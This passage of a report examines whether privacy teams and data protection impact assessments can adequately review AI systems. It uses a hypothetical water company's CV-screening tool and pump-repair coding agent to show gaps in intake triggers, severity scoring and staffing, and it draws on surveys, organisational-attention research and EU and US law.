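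Both federations would keep the DPO out of decisions about which AI to deploy. Their main disagreement is whether the DPO should check compliance with rules that go beyond personal data. EFDPO's best argument for giving the DPO this role is that the GDPR and the AI Act both judge risk mainly by its effect on individuals, whereas cybersecurity and operational risk management usually start from the damage to the organisation. That is a good reason to let a DPO review a recruitment tool that might treat applicants unfairly, but a much weaker reason to put the DPO in charge of a coding agent that might attack other companies' networks, where there may be no identifiable person whose risk the DPO could assess.

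DPOs mostly favour a larger role. In a French survey, 71% wanted the job to include monitoring compliance with the AI Act, rising to 76% among the most specialised. They have a professional interest in expanding the role, and 37% saw AI as a career opportunity. In her foreword to the survey, CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, finds the positions for and against this expansion legitimate and recalls that CNIL had a similar debate about its own role under the Act.

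Lawyers offer a more practical solution. Jarbekk advises companies that have no duty to appoint a DPO, and do not want the formal obligations the GDPR attaches to the role, to give their privacy specialist another title. A "head of privacy and AI" who is not the DPO can chair the committee, set conditions and take responsibility for the strategy. A company that must have a DPO can give the two roles to different people, as Uber does with its chief privacy officer and its DPO. The head of privacy and AI can then make decisions but lacks the DPO's protection against dismissal.

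A DPO who takes on AI oversight would not necessarily keep Article 38's protection for the whole job. The article protects the officer in performing the DPO's own tasks, all of which concern personal data. If a DPO tells the board that the credit model uses customers' health data unlawfully, the article bars the company from punishing the officer for it. But if the same DPO warns that a coding agent with no access to personal data could help criminals attack a hospital, the article's wording offers no clear protection. EFDPO acknowledges that an AI governance officer needs a position like the DPO's but has no "statutory backing" for it. A company can write equivalent terms into the job, including a separate budget, a direct line to the board and a promise of no retaliation, but it can also remove them.

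## How a privacy assessment becomes an AI risk review

A privacy team that takes on AI usually reviews it by adding questions to the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) it already has, because this is easier than designing a new review. But the DPIA also comes with rules about which projects to assess and whose harm to count, and those rules can let a dangerous system through even if the added questions are good.

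### Why companies reused the DPIA

Companies were already using privacy assessments to manage AI risk before ChatGPT was released. LaLonde and Kanthasamy report that more than 40% of the respondents who were designing AI governance in IAPP's 2022 research were using existing privacy assessments this way. IAPP ran that study with the advisory firm FTI Consulting and drew heavily on privacy leaders, so the share among companies in general was probably lower.

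The DPIA suited AI review because it is a form of self-assessment. Until 2018, EU law made companies notify regulators of most data processing in advance. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) explains that under the GDPR, a company judges its own project and must be able to show its reasoning. At a minimum, Article 35 requires the company to describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to individuals, and list the planned safeguards. Companies that wanted to review AI had little else to copy. According to *IAPP Report*, a CPO Magazine article on the IAPP-FTI study, the AI frameworks available at the time were voluntary and defined risk in different ways.

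Later studies found the same habit but did not measure it. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) drew on workshops and interviews with more than 60 companies for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works closely with corporate privacy leaders. Berrick found that a growing number were fitting AI impact assessments into existing risk processes, and that chief privacy officers were updating their DPIAs to do this. IAPP's 2025 report gives adding AI questions to privacy documents as a common example of how companies adapt their privacy programmes. It also quotes Navrina Singh, the head of Credo AI, complaining that AI assessments are inconsistent across organisations.

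An imaginary water company shows how such a review works. Its human resources department wants a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Its engineers want a coding agent to repair the programs that run the pumps. The agent can change those programs while they are in use, but it has no access to personal data.

### The intake trigger

Article 35 names three kinds of processing that always require a DPIA:

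- automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records
- large-scale monitoring of public places

For other projects, European regulators have published nine criteria, including scoring people, combining datasets, handling children's or employees' data, and using innovative technology. Rijo notes that a project that meets two of them will usually need a DPIA, though one can be enough.

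The water company's CV tool needs a DPIA because it scores people and uses new technology. The coding agent is also new technology, but the company has no duty to write a DPIA for it because the criteria apply only to the processing of personal data.

Companies can set broader criteria for when an AI system needs an assessment, but at first few had settled on any. Only 30% of organisations in the IAPP-FTI study had a formal process for deciding this, and CPO Magazine describes wide variation among them. Some assessed every AI application that used personally identifiable information, while others did a review whenever somebody added a data source.

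By 2024 the triggers were more varied. The companies Berrick consulted started assessments when a law required one, when they were developing a new product or using an existing technology in a new way, or when somebody spotted an ethical or business risk. Several sent every project through a single intake process that covered all kinds of risk. Neither study counts the companies that still assess a project only if it involves personal data, so it is unclear how often a project like the coding agent would go unreviewed.

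Some governments' criteria for requiring an assessment would probably cover it. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *1. Basic information* lists criteria for federal agencies, including the use of personal data. Another criterion is that the AI could significantly affect the public without human review, which is true of an agent that can stop the pumps. The Queensland Government's *FAIRA LITE framework* offers a light assessment for limited trials of AI, but not for projects that could affect safety-critical systems.

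If the use of personal data triggers the review, people must also be able to recognise personal data, and some of the French data protection officers whom CNIL surveyed did not know whether their organisation's AI systems used any. An EU reform that may change the legal definition of personal data is still under negotiation, and the Council of the EU announced the member states' position in October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

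The trigger matters more than any later step, because a questionnaire can't help with a project that never reaches it. But even if the water company screened every AI project, regardless of the data involved, other things could still go wrong.

### The inventory entry

A data protection impact assessment identifies a project by the name used in the company's records of data processing. Those records give the privacy team a ready-made inventory, but it lists uses of data rather than AI systems. One model might appear under five entries, or under none if it handles no personal data.

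Companies therefore need a separate list of their AI systems, but only 30% of organisations in the IAPP-FTI study had a central inventory of models. A company cannot easily list systems it does not control, and LaLonde and Kanthasamy found that 57% of respondents to IAPP's 2023 survey who used AI reported a lack of control over its deployment within their organisation.

Boston Consulting Group built its own software to record every internal and client project, according to IAPP. Consultants get a first view of the risks before a project starts. If the project goes ahead, specialists assess its business, technical, security, data protection, legal and ethical risks. Because the software records every project, it would include a coding agent even if the agent never used personal data.

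A company that kept only privacy records would have no record of the agent. The omission might do no harm at first, while the engineers remember what they have installed. It would matter a year later, when the supplier releases a more capable model and nobody has a list of the systems that use it.

### The questionnaire

Some companies in Berrick's study added AI questions to their data protection impact assessment questionnaire, removed duplicates and sent it to the team leading the project. The new questions typically covered how the developer had trained the model, what the system could and could not do, and who would use it. Most companies also considered uses that the designers had not intended, so misuse might come up.

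Suppliers often cannot or will not answer such questions. The salesperson may not know, the developer may consider the information a trade secret, and the training data may be too large for anyone to describe well. Some companies also examine well-known suppliers less closely. This may be sensible for data handling, since a large supplier can afford good security, but it is a poor approach to dangerous capabilities, because the best-known suppliers tend to sell the most capable models.

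Berrick lists nine sets of questions about harm that companies commonly ask. Six concern sensitive uses, discrimination, data leaks, individual rights, demeaning output or access to things like education and finance, and one concerns accuracy. The other two cover system failure and misuse, but only their effects on the system's users and the people it makes decisions about. If a water company's coding agent caused an outage, the residents who lost water would fall into neither group. An engineer who read the questions literally could therefore leave them out.

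Privacy teams are only one source of this focus. Berrick found that deployers worried about the personal data in the AI systems they used, while developers concentrated on the risks of building the model. Some companies focused most on threats to their own business, such as employees pasting trade secrets into a chatbot.

### Two templates compared

Published templates show more exactly what teams have to consider. European data-protection authorities drafted the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) for general use and adopted it for public consultation in March 2026. The EDPB expects every EU authority to adopt the final version or make its own form compatible. Companies can still use another format that meets Article 35, as Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* points out.

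Microsoft (2022) wrote the other template, the Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template, for its own product teams and then released it to the public. It did not grow out of a DPIA. Microsoft's *Tools and practices* still offers it, and New Zealand officials used it to assess a government chatbot in the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*. At Microsoft, the assessment applies to every AI system, including those that use no personal data.

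In the table, a question counts towards a group of risks if it names a harm in that group or a safeguard against one. A question can count towards several groups, but questions that leave the team to identify harms itself do not count towards any.

| Group of risks | EDPB template (33 fields) | Microsoft template (27 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and bias harms | 20 | 4 |
| Misuse | 0 | 2 |
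| Dangerous capabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 3 |

The EDPB's other 13 fields identify the project, describe how it handles data or record the final decision. Its zeros for misuse and loss of control are slightly strict, because one field covers malfunctions, cyberattacks and other abnormal events, and a team could use it to describe an AI system that criminals abuse or that stops following instructions. Counting that field would raise both counts to one. But the team must describe the effects on data subjects, the people whose data the company processes, so the field still wouldn't cover the pumps.

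Microsoft's two questions on misuse are broader. Product teams have to describe how intentional or unintentional misuse could hurt each person or group with a stake in the system, and say whether it could cause serious injury or restrict human rights. They also answer questions about control by naming the people who will oversee the system after launch and choosing one of five levels of human involvement. These range from people only responding to alerts to the system doing nothing until a person approves. Asking about oversight would be useful for the water company's agent, though Microsoft does not ask whether a system might evade the people overseeing it.

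Neither template includes a question about capabilities that could enable mass harm. Microsoft wrote its form before ChatGPT was released, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* mentions another way of finding risks, threat modelling, in which staff work out how somebody might attack or abuse a system. The missing question therefore doesn't show that Microsoft ignores dangerous capabilities, but a company that copied only the form would have no prompt to consider them.

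The EDPB designed its form to document compliance with one law, so the comparison shows what a privacy team starts with rather than what it ends up using. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* is closer to what a privacy team might use for AI. It combines a DPIA with the fundamental rights assessment that the EU AI Act requires in some cases. Its first question is whether the project uses personal data, but a later one is whether the AI could affect the rights of third parties, even if they are not data subjects. The data-protection part takes up about 40 of the 64 pages and the fundamental rights part about five. The template's contents page has no heading for misuse, dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

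### The risk score

After the questionnaire, the team rates each risk. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) describes the usual formula, which multiplies the likelihood of a harmful event by its severity. Companies choose their own scales, often with two to five levels. The EDPB measures severity by the effect on data subjects. Article 35 refers more broadly to the rights and freedoms of "natural persons", but it applies only when a project processes personal data.

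Suppose the water company rates severity for data subjects and likelihood from 1 to 4, multiplies the two, and requires a full review for scores of 8 or more. The CV tool gets 3 for severity because it could unfairly deny applicants a job, and 3 for likelihood because the developer trained it on past hiring decisions. Its score of 9 leads to a full review. The coding agent is just as likely to cause harm by installing a bad change, but it gets 1 for severity because it involves nobody's data, so it scores 3 and doesn't get a full review.

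| System | Whose harm counts | Severity × likelihood | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | Data subjects | 3 × 3 | 9 | Full review |
| Coding agent | Data subjects | 1 × 3 | 3 | Passes |
| Coding agent | Anyone affected | 4 × 3 | 12 | Full review |

The privacy analyst has applied the scale correctly in the second row. A better estimate of likelihood would not move the agent above the CV tool, because a system with a severity of 1 can score at most 4. Once the company counts harm to anyone affected, a loss of clean water gets the highest severity and the agent ranks above the CV tool. The CV tool still scores 9, so the wider scale takes attention away from job applicants only by adding to the reviewers' workload.

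Multiplying severity by likelihood can also give a rare disaster a low score, even on the wider scale. If the engineers could argue that a serious pump failure was very unlikely, the agent would score 4 × 1 = 4 and pass. Privacy practice already addresses this problem, as the EDPB warns that a risk may be unacceptable if the harm would be extremely serious, however rarely it might happen. A company could send every system with a severity of 4 to full review, which would work well for rare disasters if the company counted harm to anyone.

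Scores also depend on the judgement of people who may want the project to go ahead. FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks in a DPIA as low and still received a fine under Article 35, according to Rijo. This judgement is harder for AI. Berrick found that companies struggled to estimate likelihood when a general-purpose model had many possible uses or when users changed how they worked with it. Many also lacked an agreed way to measure the harm.

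### Mitigations

A DPIA team tries to reduce the risks it has found and then scores them again. The new score is the residual risk. Typical privacy measures include collecting less data, deleting it sooner and encrypting it. For AI, companies in Berrick's study added human review, limits on how staff could use the system, and tests of whether it worked equally well for different groups. At the water company, recruiters could check every rejection and test whether the CV tool marked women down. If these checks reduced the likelihood from 3 to 2, the score would fall to 6.

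Some companies also test how a system behaves under attack. IAPP reports that employees from any department at TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, can join a "Purple Team" that tries to break AI tools and then suggests fixes. The company's Data & Trust Office uses the results before it releases a tool to staff or customers. Such testing could reveal misuses that someone filling in a form would not think of.

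Problems arise when a team fixes only the part of a risk that it measures. If the engineers had carelessly given the coding agent access to the customer billing database, the severity for data subjects might be 3, and the score of 9 would send the agent to full review. The privacy team would sensibly tell the engineers to remove the access, and the score would drop back to 3. The agent would then start work on the pumps, and the completed review might reassure managers more than no review would.

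### Sign-off

The EDPB's form has a space for the data protection officer's advice and ends with four possible decisions: reject the project, approve it, approve it on conditions, or consult the data-protection authority. A company must consult the authority before going ahead with a project whose residual risk is high. Rijo explains that the authority has eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases.

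Companies often add a committee for AI reviews. Berrick found committees that brought together legal, security, ethics and privacy staff, and some companies took high-risk projects to senior leaders, potentially including the chief executive. The review route varied between companies, as did the amount of risk they would accept. One company set separate limits for different risks. It would accept no cybersecurity risk but was more willing to accept the risks of lending to teenagers. A company with limits like these might stop the coding agent on security grounds even if the agent had a low privacy score.

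Committees also face commercial pressure. When some risk managers called a use of AI very risky, leaders resisted and asked them to focus on managing the risk instead. A privacy officer in that position can cite Article 35 of the GDPR and the duty to consult the data protection authority. Someone who objects to the coding agent has no such GDPR requirements to cite, and can only try to persuade leaders unless another law or a company rule applies.

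### Monitoring after launch

A company must review its DPIA at least when the risk changes. The EDPB's form has two boxes for this, one for changes in the data processing and one for changes in the organisational or social context. Microsoft has a stricter rule that requires teams to update the AI impact assessment at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

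Repeated reviews matter more for AI than for most software because some problems appear only in use. Berrick describes a chatbot that produces few stereotypes in testing but meets different conditions once customers use it. Many companies assess a system several times, but they disagree about who should monitor it between assessments. In some, the department that uses the system monitors it, and legal, risk or audit staff check that work later. In others, a legal, technology or data ethics team does most of the monitoring.

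A team that reviews a system only when its use of data changes can miss increases in the system's capabilities. For example, the supplier of the water company's agent might replace the underlying model with one that is much better at finding security flaws. The agent would have the same permissions and still handle no personal data, so a privacy analyst might see no reason to review it again. But an attacker who took over the agent could now do far more damage.

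### When better questions help

Defenders of privacy-led review can reply that good forms already cover wider harms and that any privacy team could adopt one. For many systems, adopting such a form would be enough. A supermarket's customer-service chatbot handles names and orders, so it would be reviewed even under a narrow trigger. If the form includes Microsoft's question about misuse, someone has to consider whether a fraudster could persuade the chatbot to hand over a customer's account. The customer is a data subject, so the harm also counts in the score.

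The same question helps with the coding agent only if the company also changes which projects it reviews and how it scores severity. If it reviews only projects that use personal data, the engineers never receive the form. If it reviews the agent but keeps the old severity scale, the engineers will describe the danger to the pumps accurately, but the analyst will score it 3 and the agent will pass.

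Wider triggers would add to privacy teams' workload. The average team already carries out hundreds of assessments a year, and a rule covering every use of AI would include employees who ask a chatbot to shorten an email. Some companies in Berrick's study used one assessment for several similar systems, though they found it hard to say how similar the systems had to be. Australia's DTA excludes incidental and lower-risk uses to avoid a similar burden. But the exclusion has to depend on what a system can do, or the coding agent will again go unassessed.

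An agent that passes the privacy team's review may still face reviews by other teams. The water company's security staff might refuse to give it access to the pumps, or its engineers might require a person to approve every change. The danger of missing a risk is greatest when managers treat the adapted DPIA as the company's whole AI review and no other team thinks it is responsible for checking. This could happen under any department that borrows the form, including IT, and a privacy team can change the form's trigger and severity scale without handing AI governance to another department.

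## Staff, skills and what reviewers notice

A privacy team will rewrite its assessment form only if somebody notices that the form leaves out a danger. According to an old theory in organisational research, people might not notice because their department's training and goals direct their attention to the problems they usually handle. A privacy reviewer looking at the water company's coding agent might therefore ask what customer data it can read and never think about the pumps. But privacy teams are also short of money, staff and technical knowledge, so they could overlook the pumps even if their attention weren't biased.

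### The steel company experiment

DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon published the classic test in 1958. Twenty-three executives from one large manufacturer took part while attending a company training programme. Each read a long business-school case about a steel company and wrote down its most important problem, meaning the one a new president should deal with first.

| Executive's department | Number | Named sales | Named unclear organisation | Named human relations |
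|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Production | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Accounting | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the sales executives saw a sales problem, and most of the production executives saw a muddled organisation. The three who named human relations worked in public relations, industrial relations and the medical department. The executives had been asked to think like a president, so Dearborn and Simon doubted that they were simply arguing for their own departments. They concluded that the executives had learned, through years of pursuing a department's goals, to notice some facts and overlook others.

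The three accountants who named sales all had jobs that involved analysing how profitable products were, which may explain why the accountants look like an exception. A person's duties may therefore matter more than the name of their department. A privacy officer who spends half the week on data breaches might think of attackers sooner than one who mostly reviews contracts.

The experiment was so small that if one sales executive had answered differently, the share naming sales would have fallen from 83% to 67%. The executives also weren't randomly assigned to departments, so people who already thought about customers may have chosen to work in sales. And because executives had to name only one problem, the results can't show whether a privacy officer who put a data leak first would have put sabotage second.

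### Asking for more than one problem

James Walsh's 1988 study of mid-career managers cast doubt on the theory. He found little sign that their professional backgrounds narrowed the range of problems they identified in a business case.

Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, replicated both studies and traced the disagreement to differences in procedure. Managers noticed a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to identify more. This makes the theory less discouraging for privacy-led review, because a company can change the question much more easily than a reviewer's background. A privacy analyst whose form asks for "the main risk" is likely to name the kind they deal with every day, but if the form asks for ten risks, they might also list the pumps.

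Beyer and colleagues also found that managers' experience in an area was mostly linked to noticing less of something, rather than more. If that applies to privacy staff, their experience might do little to help them notice privacy problems and still lead them to overlook other kinds. But the managers were reading about general business problems, not AI, so the same pattern may not hold for privacy staff who review AI.

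For its 2026 index of digital risks, IAPP asked nearly 600 people in privacy, AI governance, cybersecurity law and related fields to choose their top three risks from a list of 22. A respondent who left out a risk may have ranked it fourth, so the answers measure priorities and cannot show which risks the profession overlooks.

### Attention as a property of the company

William Ocasio's "attention-based view of the firm", published in 1997, puts less weight on what individuals know and think. In this view, decision-makers' actions depend on which issues and answers they focus on, and their focus depends on the situation they are in. The company shapes that situation through its rules, resources and relationships, which determine which issues reach which people, in which meetings and through which procedures.

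The two accounts lead to different predictions about a security engineer who moves to the privacy team. If training mainly determines what people notice, she will still think about how an attacker could hijack a coding agent. On Ocasio's account, her attention will gradually shift to whatever the privacy team's meetings, forms and deadlines require her to consider. If the team sees only projects that use personal data, she may never hear about the agent.

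Ocasio's version fits the criticism of privacy-led governance better, because that criticism is about where a company puts the work. It also suggests that hiring people with wider skills would not be enough without changing the intake trigger. However, it is a theoretical framework rather than an experiment, and it covers so many influences (procedures, money, status, personal contacts) that it could explain almost any pattern of neglect after the fact.

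ISACA, an association for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, observes that regulation can give privacy teams a shared understanding of what to focus on. That may help a team with too much to do, but it also means the law could be determining what the team focuses on. If so, the same law might lead an IT department to focus on much the same things.

### Fewer people with more to do

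ISACA's latest annual survey (2026) covered more than 1,800 privacy professionals among its members and contacts worldwide. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Forty-three percent of respondents called their privacy budget underfunded and 36% called it appropriate. Half expected their budget to fall in the next 12 months.

The drop in the median from eight to five could reflect a change in who answered the survey rather than cuts to teams. For example, a larger share of small companies in the second survey would lower the median even if no team shrank. But respondents' pessimism about next year's budget suggests that at least some of the shrinkage is real.

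Cisco's survey gives a more positive picture. ITPro reports that 93% of respondents planned further investment to keep up with the complexity of AI and the expectations of customers and regulators. But Cisco surveyed IT and security staff, who may have counted spending on data systems that never reaches the privacy team. A privacy programme could also take on more subjects while its team shrinks. AI review would then compete with thousands of routine requests for the smaller team's time.

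In the ISACA survey, 47% of respondents said their team had too few people in technical roles, compared with 37% for legal and compliance roles. Just over half saw skills gaps among privacy professionals, most often in technical expertise. The most common obstacle to running a privacy programme was managing the risks of new technologies. A team without engineers could read a supplier's description of a coding agent carefully and still not realise that an agent allowed to change a program can also break it.

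But one of ISACA's results counts against the idea that shared professional training narrows these teams' view. Fifty-five percent of respondents said that at least half of their privacy staff had started in a completely different field, while only 25% said that at least half had begun in privacy and stayed there. ISACA does not say which fields they came from, and its membership leans towards technology, so the result may not hold for teams made up mainly of lawyers. Still, the result means that many privacy reviewers bring habits from other fields. If they overlook misuse anyway, their current duties are a more likely cause than their training.

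### What AI governance teams lack

The IAPP survey from spring 2024 asked specifically about AI governance, whichever department led it. The two most common difficulties, each chosen by 49% of respondents, were poor understanding of AI and its underlying technologies and poor understanding of the organisation's compliance obligations. Most respondents (64%) considered the AI governance budget insufficient for the organisation's obligations and objectives, while 18% considered it sufficient and 19% were unsure. Only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no additional staff in the coming year.

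Respondents were less likely to blame their leaders, with just 10% naming a lack of board support. Boards generally approve of AI governance, yet most of the people doing it find their budgets too small. Even at organisations spending between $1 million and $4.9 million on it, 55% called the budget insufficient.

Larger budgets might not do much to improve understanding of AI. Among respondents who reported poor understanding, 68% also called the budget insufficient, compared with about 60% of everyone else (calculated from the overall figures). The small difference suggests that many organisations with adequate budgets also struggle to understand the technology. A shortage of qualified AI professionals was more closely tied to money, as 77% of those who reported one also called the budget insufficient.

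None of these figures compares privacy-led organisations with others. An IT department would presumably understand the technology better and the legal obligations worse, but the survey results cannot confirm this. They also do not distinguish between kinds of understanding. A respondent who ticked "lack of understanding of AI" may have meant that colleagues could not explain how a credit model reaches its decisions, which is a fairness problem, or that nobody knew whether a coding agent could write an exploit.

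There are some signs that organisations are looking for people with the relevant expertise. IAPP names red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as a skill that AI governance will increasingly need. At Kroll, a company that advises on financial and other risks, the core AI governance group includes red-teamers and other offensive security staff as well as lawyers and privacy specialists. However, Kroll already had these staff because it sells their expertise to clients. Only 8% of all survey respondents said their organisation was recruiting AI governance professionals of any kind.

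### What employers ask for

Job advertisements provide evidence about the privacy profession that does not depend on its members' opinions. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, collected US privacy postings from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025 and kept 1,143 that mentioned a specific privacy responsibility. They used a program to search the text for words and phrases, including "artificial intelligence" and the names of certificates and laws. They then used topic modelling to group postings with similar wording, and agreed on a label for each of the 18 resulting groups.

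The term "artificial intelligence" appeared in 51% of the postings, and 68 job titles included "AI". Some of these were existing jobs with AI added to the title, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". But the group the researchers labelled "AI/ML Risk Monitoring" contained only 3.8% of the postings, or about 44 jobs. Another 1.7% were in a group about the legal governance of AI. The two largest groups, security compliance and healthcare privacy, together accounted for 38%.

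The 3.8% figure is the share of jobs whose advertisements are mainly about monitoring AI risk, and the share that involve some monitoring is probably higher. A single mention is enough for the word search to count a posting, whereas the topic model places each posting in at most one group based on its overall wording. The model could easily put a hospital job that involved checking AI tools for dangerous errors in the healthcare group, and it put about 13% of the postings in no group. The gap between the two main figures therefore comes partly from the methods, and it doesn't prove that employers talk about AI but rarely ask anyone to watch its risks.

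Even the 44 jobs may have little to do with misuse or loss of control. Yener and colleagues describe the work as monitoring AI models for regulatory compliance and advising privacy teams on AI ethics. They did not sort the postings by the kinds of harm applicants would have to consider, so the results don't show how many employers wanted someone to think about fraud or cyberattacks.

The certificates are more revealing because an employer has to choose to name them:

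| Certificate | Field | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Certified Information Privacy Professional (CIPP) | Privacy law | 373 |
| Certified Information Privacy Manager (CIPM) | Running a privacy programme | 251 |
| Certified Information Privacy Technologist (CIPT) | Privacy in technology | 169 |
| Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) | Security | 145 |
| Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) | AI governance | 16 |

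Employers mentioned the main privacy-law certificate 23 times as often as the AI governance one. The AI certificate was much newer, so the gap may be due as much to recruiters being slow to update their templates as to what employers want. But employers also mentioned a security certificate 145 times, and around a quarter of postings fell into groups connected with security or data breaches, so a fair number of employers seem to want privacy staff who know something about attackers.

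However, that sample covered more than privacy teams. The search terms included "risk and compliance", and the results included jobs such as payment compliance analyst. Some of the security expertise may therefore belong to people who would never review an AI system for a privacy team.

Job postings have other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. A posting describes the person an employer hopes to find, not the one it hires or the work that person does. Some mentions of AI may be stock phrases, and without a comparison group of other professional jobs, the researchers could not tell whether 51% was unusual. They also left out AI governance jobs advertised outside privacy, so if a company advertised for a privacy lawyer and an AI red-teamer, only the lawyer's job would have been counted.

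### What the profession teaches

Training could correct some of these gaps or pass them on. The IAPP's AI Governance Professional certificate is a natural example because privacy staff who take on AI already know the IAPP. Its official textbook, *AI Governance*, covers key concepts, governance structures, risk management, regulation and putting a programme into practice. None of those headings mentions capability testing, misuse or loss of control, though the part on risk management could cover all of them. The 2025 exam outline was more specific and included red teaming and threat modelling among the regular checks on a system's safety. A certified reviewer should therefore at least know that such tests exist, but may not be able to run one or judge its results.

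The skills framework that the IAPP published in September 2026 covers a wider range of people. Casovan and her colleagues used the IAPP's surveys from 2023 to 2026, outside research and public job profiles from several regions and industries, and sorted AI governance into eight types of work: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Testing for dangerous capabilities could fit under technical work, risk or assurance. But the eight types describe kinds of job rather than kinds of harm, so a risk specialist who worked only on biased hiring tools would still fit the framework.

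A framework built from job advertisements also describes only the work that companies already hire for. If few companies hire people to test whether an AI system could help an attacker, the framework may leave that work out, and so may the training that the IAPP hopes to base on it. The framework does reject the idea that one person or role can do all the work, which gives a privacy officer a good argument for asking for help.

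Privacy staff can also learn elsewhere. Maundrill (2026) reports in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* that ISACA is adding an AI governance credential to its range, with the stated aim of helping professionals manage AI securely. A company that wants its reviewers to think more about attackers might prefer a course from a body with roots in audit and security, although a certificate's title is a poor guide to how much of the course covers misuse.

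The privacy profession's trade press does cover catastrophic AI risks. In December 2026 the IAPP ran a column on proposals to regulate the speed of AI development, under a headline about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. Two days earlier Casovan had recommended the Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidelines on containing AI agents. A privacy officer who follows the trade press would have come across the risk of losing control of AI that week. Knowing about the risk in general does not guarantee that the officer would recognize it in a request from the engineering department.

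### Work that privacy teams hand to others

A reviewer may also leave a risk alone because it is another team's job. Troester-Falk, in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, advises privacy professionals to divide AI work into what they should keep, learn, redirect or buy. They should keep tasks such as fairness reviews and checks on how the company reuses data. They should learn enough about the technology to ask, for example, what deleting someone's data means once a developer has trained a model on it. They should redirect testing for attacks on AI systems to the security team, and controls on AI agents to engineers.

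This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. A privacy team that never tests for misuse might be neglecting the work or might have passed it to people who do it better, depending on whether another team has taken it on. Troester-Falk warns that in many organisations the security or engineering team that should do the work is overloaded or does not exist, so it falls to the privacy team by default. She wants companies to write the handover into their governance documents, because spoken agreements rarely last through a reorganisation.

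To redirect work, a reviewer also has to recognise that it raises a question for another team. The privacy analyst can send the coding agent to the security team only if she suspects that an attacker could take over the pumps, though she doesn't need to know how.

### Attention or scarcity

The surveys give good evidence that the people overseeing AI are short of money and technical knowledge. But there is very little evidence that privacy teams focus their limited resources on the wrong risks, because no survey included a question about which risks a team dropped when it ran out of time. A team that cut every kind of review by a third would complain about its budget in the same way as one that protected its privacy reviews and abandoned all others.

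More resources would have different effects under the two explanations. If scarcity is the main problem, a privacy team that gets two more analysts should start looking at misuse as well as privacy. If attention is the main problem, the new analysts will mostly clear the backlog of DPIAs. A company that has recently enlarged its team could check this by comparing the risks its reviewers recorded before and after.

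The two problems could also reinforce each other. The replication by Beyer and colleagues suggests that people take a broader view when someone presses them to go beyond their first answer. An analyst with nine other assessments due that week is likely to stop at the first answer. A modest professional bias would then matter more in a small, busy team than in a well-staffed one.

Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by asking privacy, security and engineering staff to review the water company's coding agent and name the most important risk, then nine more. If the privacy staff named the pumps only on the longer list, a better form would solve much of the problem, but if they never named them, the company would need to involve other people in its reviews. To separate the effect of the department from that of training, the researchers could include security specialists who now work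 in privacy teams and see whether their answers had come to resemble those of their new colleagues.

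## What the law punishes and how that sets priorities

A privacy analyst may ignore the water company's pumps because she focuses on risks that carry fines, rather than because she is narrow-minded or overworked. Regulators can fine her employer heavily for mishandling job applicants' data, but data-protection law doesn't cover a coding agent that handles no personal data. If companies manage the risks for which they can be fined or sued, an IT department in charge of AI would set much the same priorities, and taking the work away from the privacy team would change little.

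American state law fits this explanation fairly well. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* observes that most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers. A few newer laws deal with catastrophes, but they apply to the companies that build the most advanced models.

### Duties, dates and maximum fines

| Rules | Who must comply | Main risks | Start date | Maximum fine |
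|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Companies that handle Europeans' personal data | Privacy, some bias | May 2018 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act bans | Developers and deployers | Manipulation, social scoring, sexual deepfakes | February 2025 (sexual deepfakes: December 2026) | €35 million or 7% |
| AI Act high-risk rules | Developers and deployers | Bias, errors, physical safety, attacks on the system | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
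| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | Dangerous capabilities, loss of control | August 2025 (fines: August 2026) | €15 million or 3% |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of such models | Catastrophic harm | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Catastrophic harm | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |

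For large companies, the maximum European fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million under the GDPR and €300 million under Article 55. California would have to prove hundreds of violations to reach either sum. Failing to carry out a DPIA has a lower GDPR limit of €10 million or 2% of turnover.

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management,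 according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Many systems will be exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a listed system already on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the water company buys its CV-screening tool next year and the developer doesn't change the design, the high-risk rules may never apply to the tool.

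### What deployers have to do

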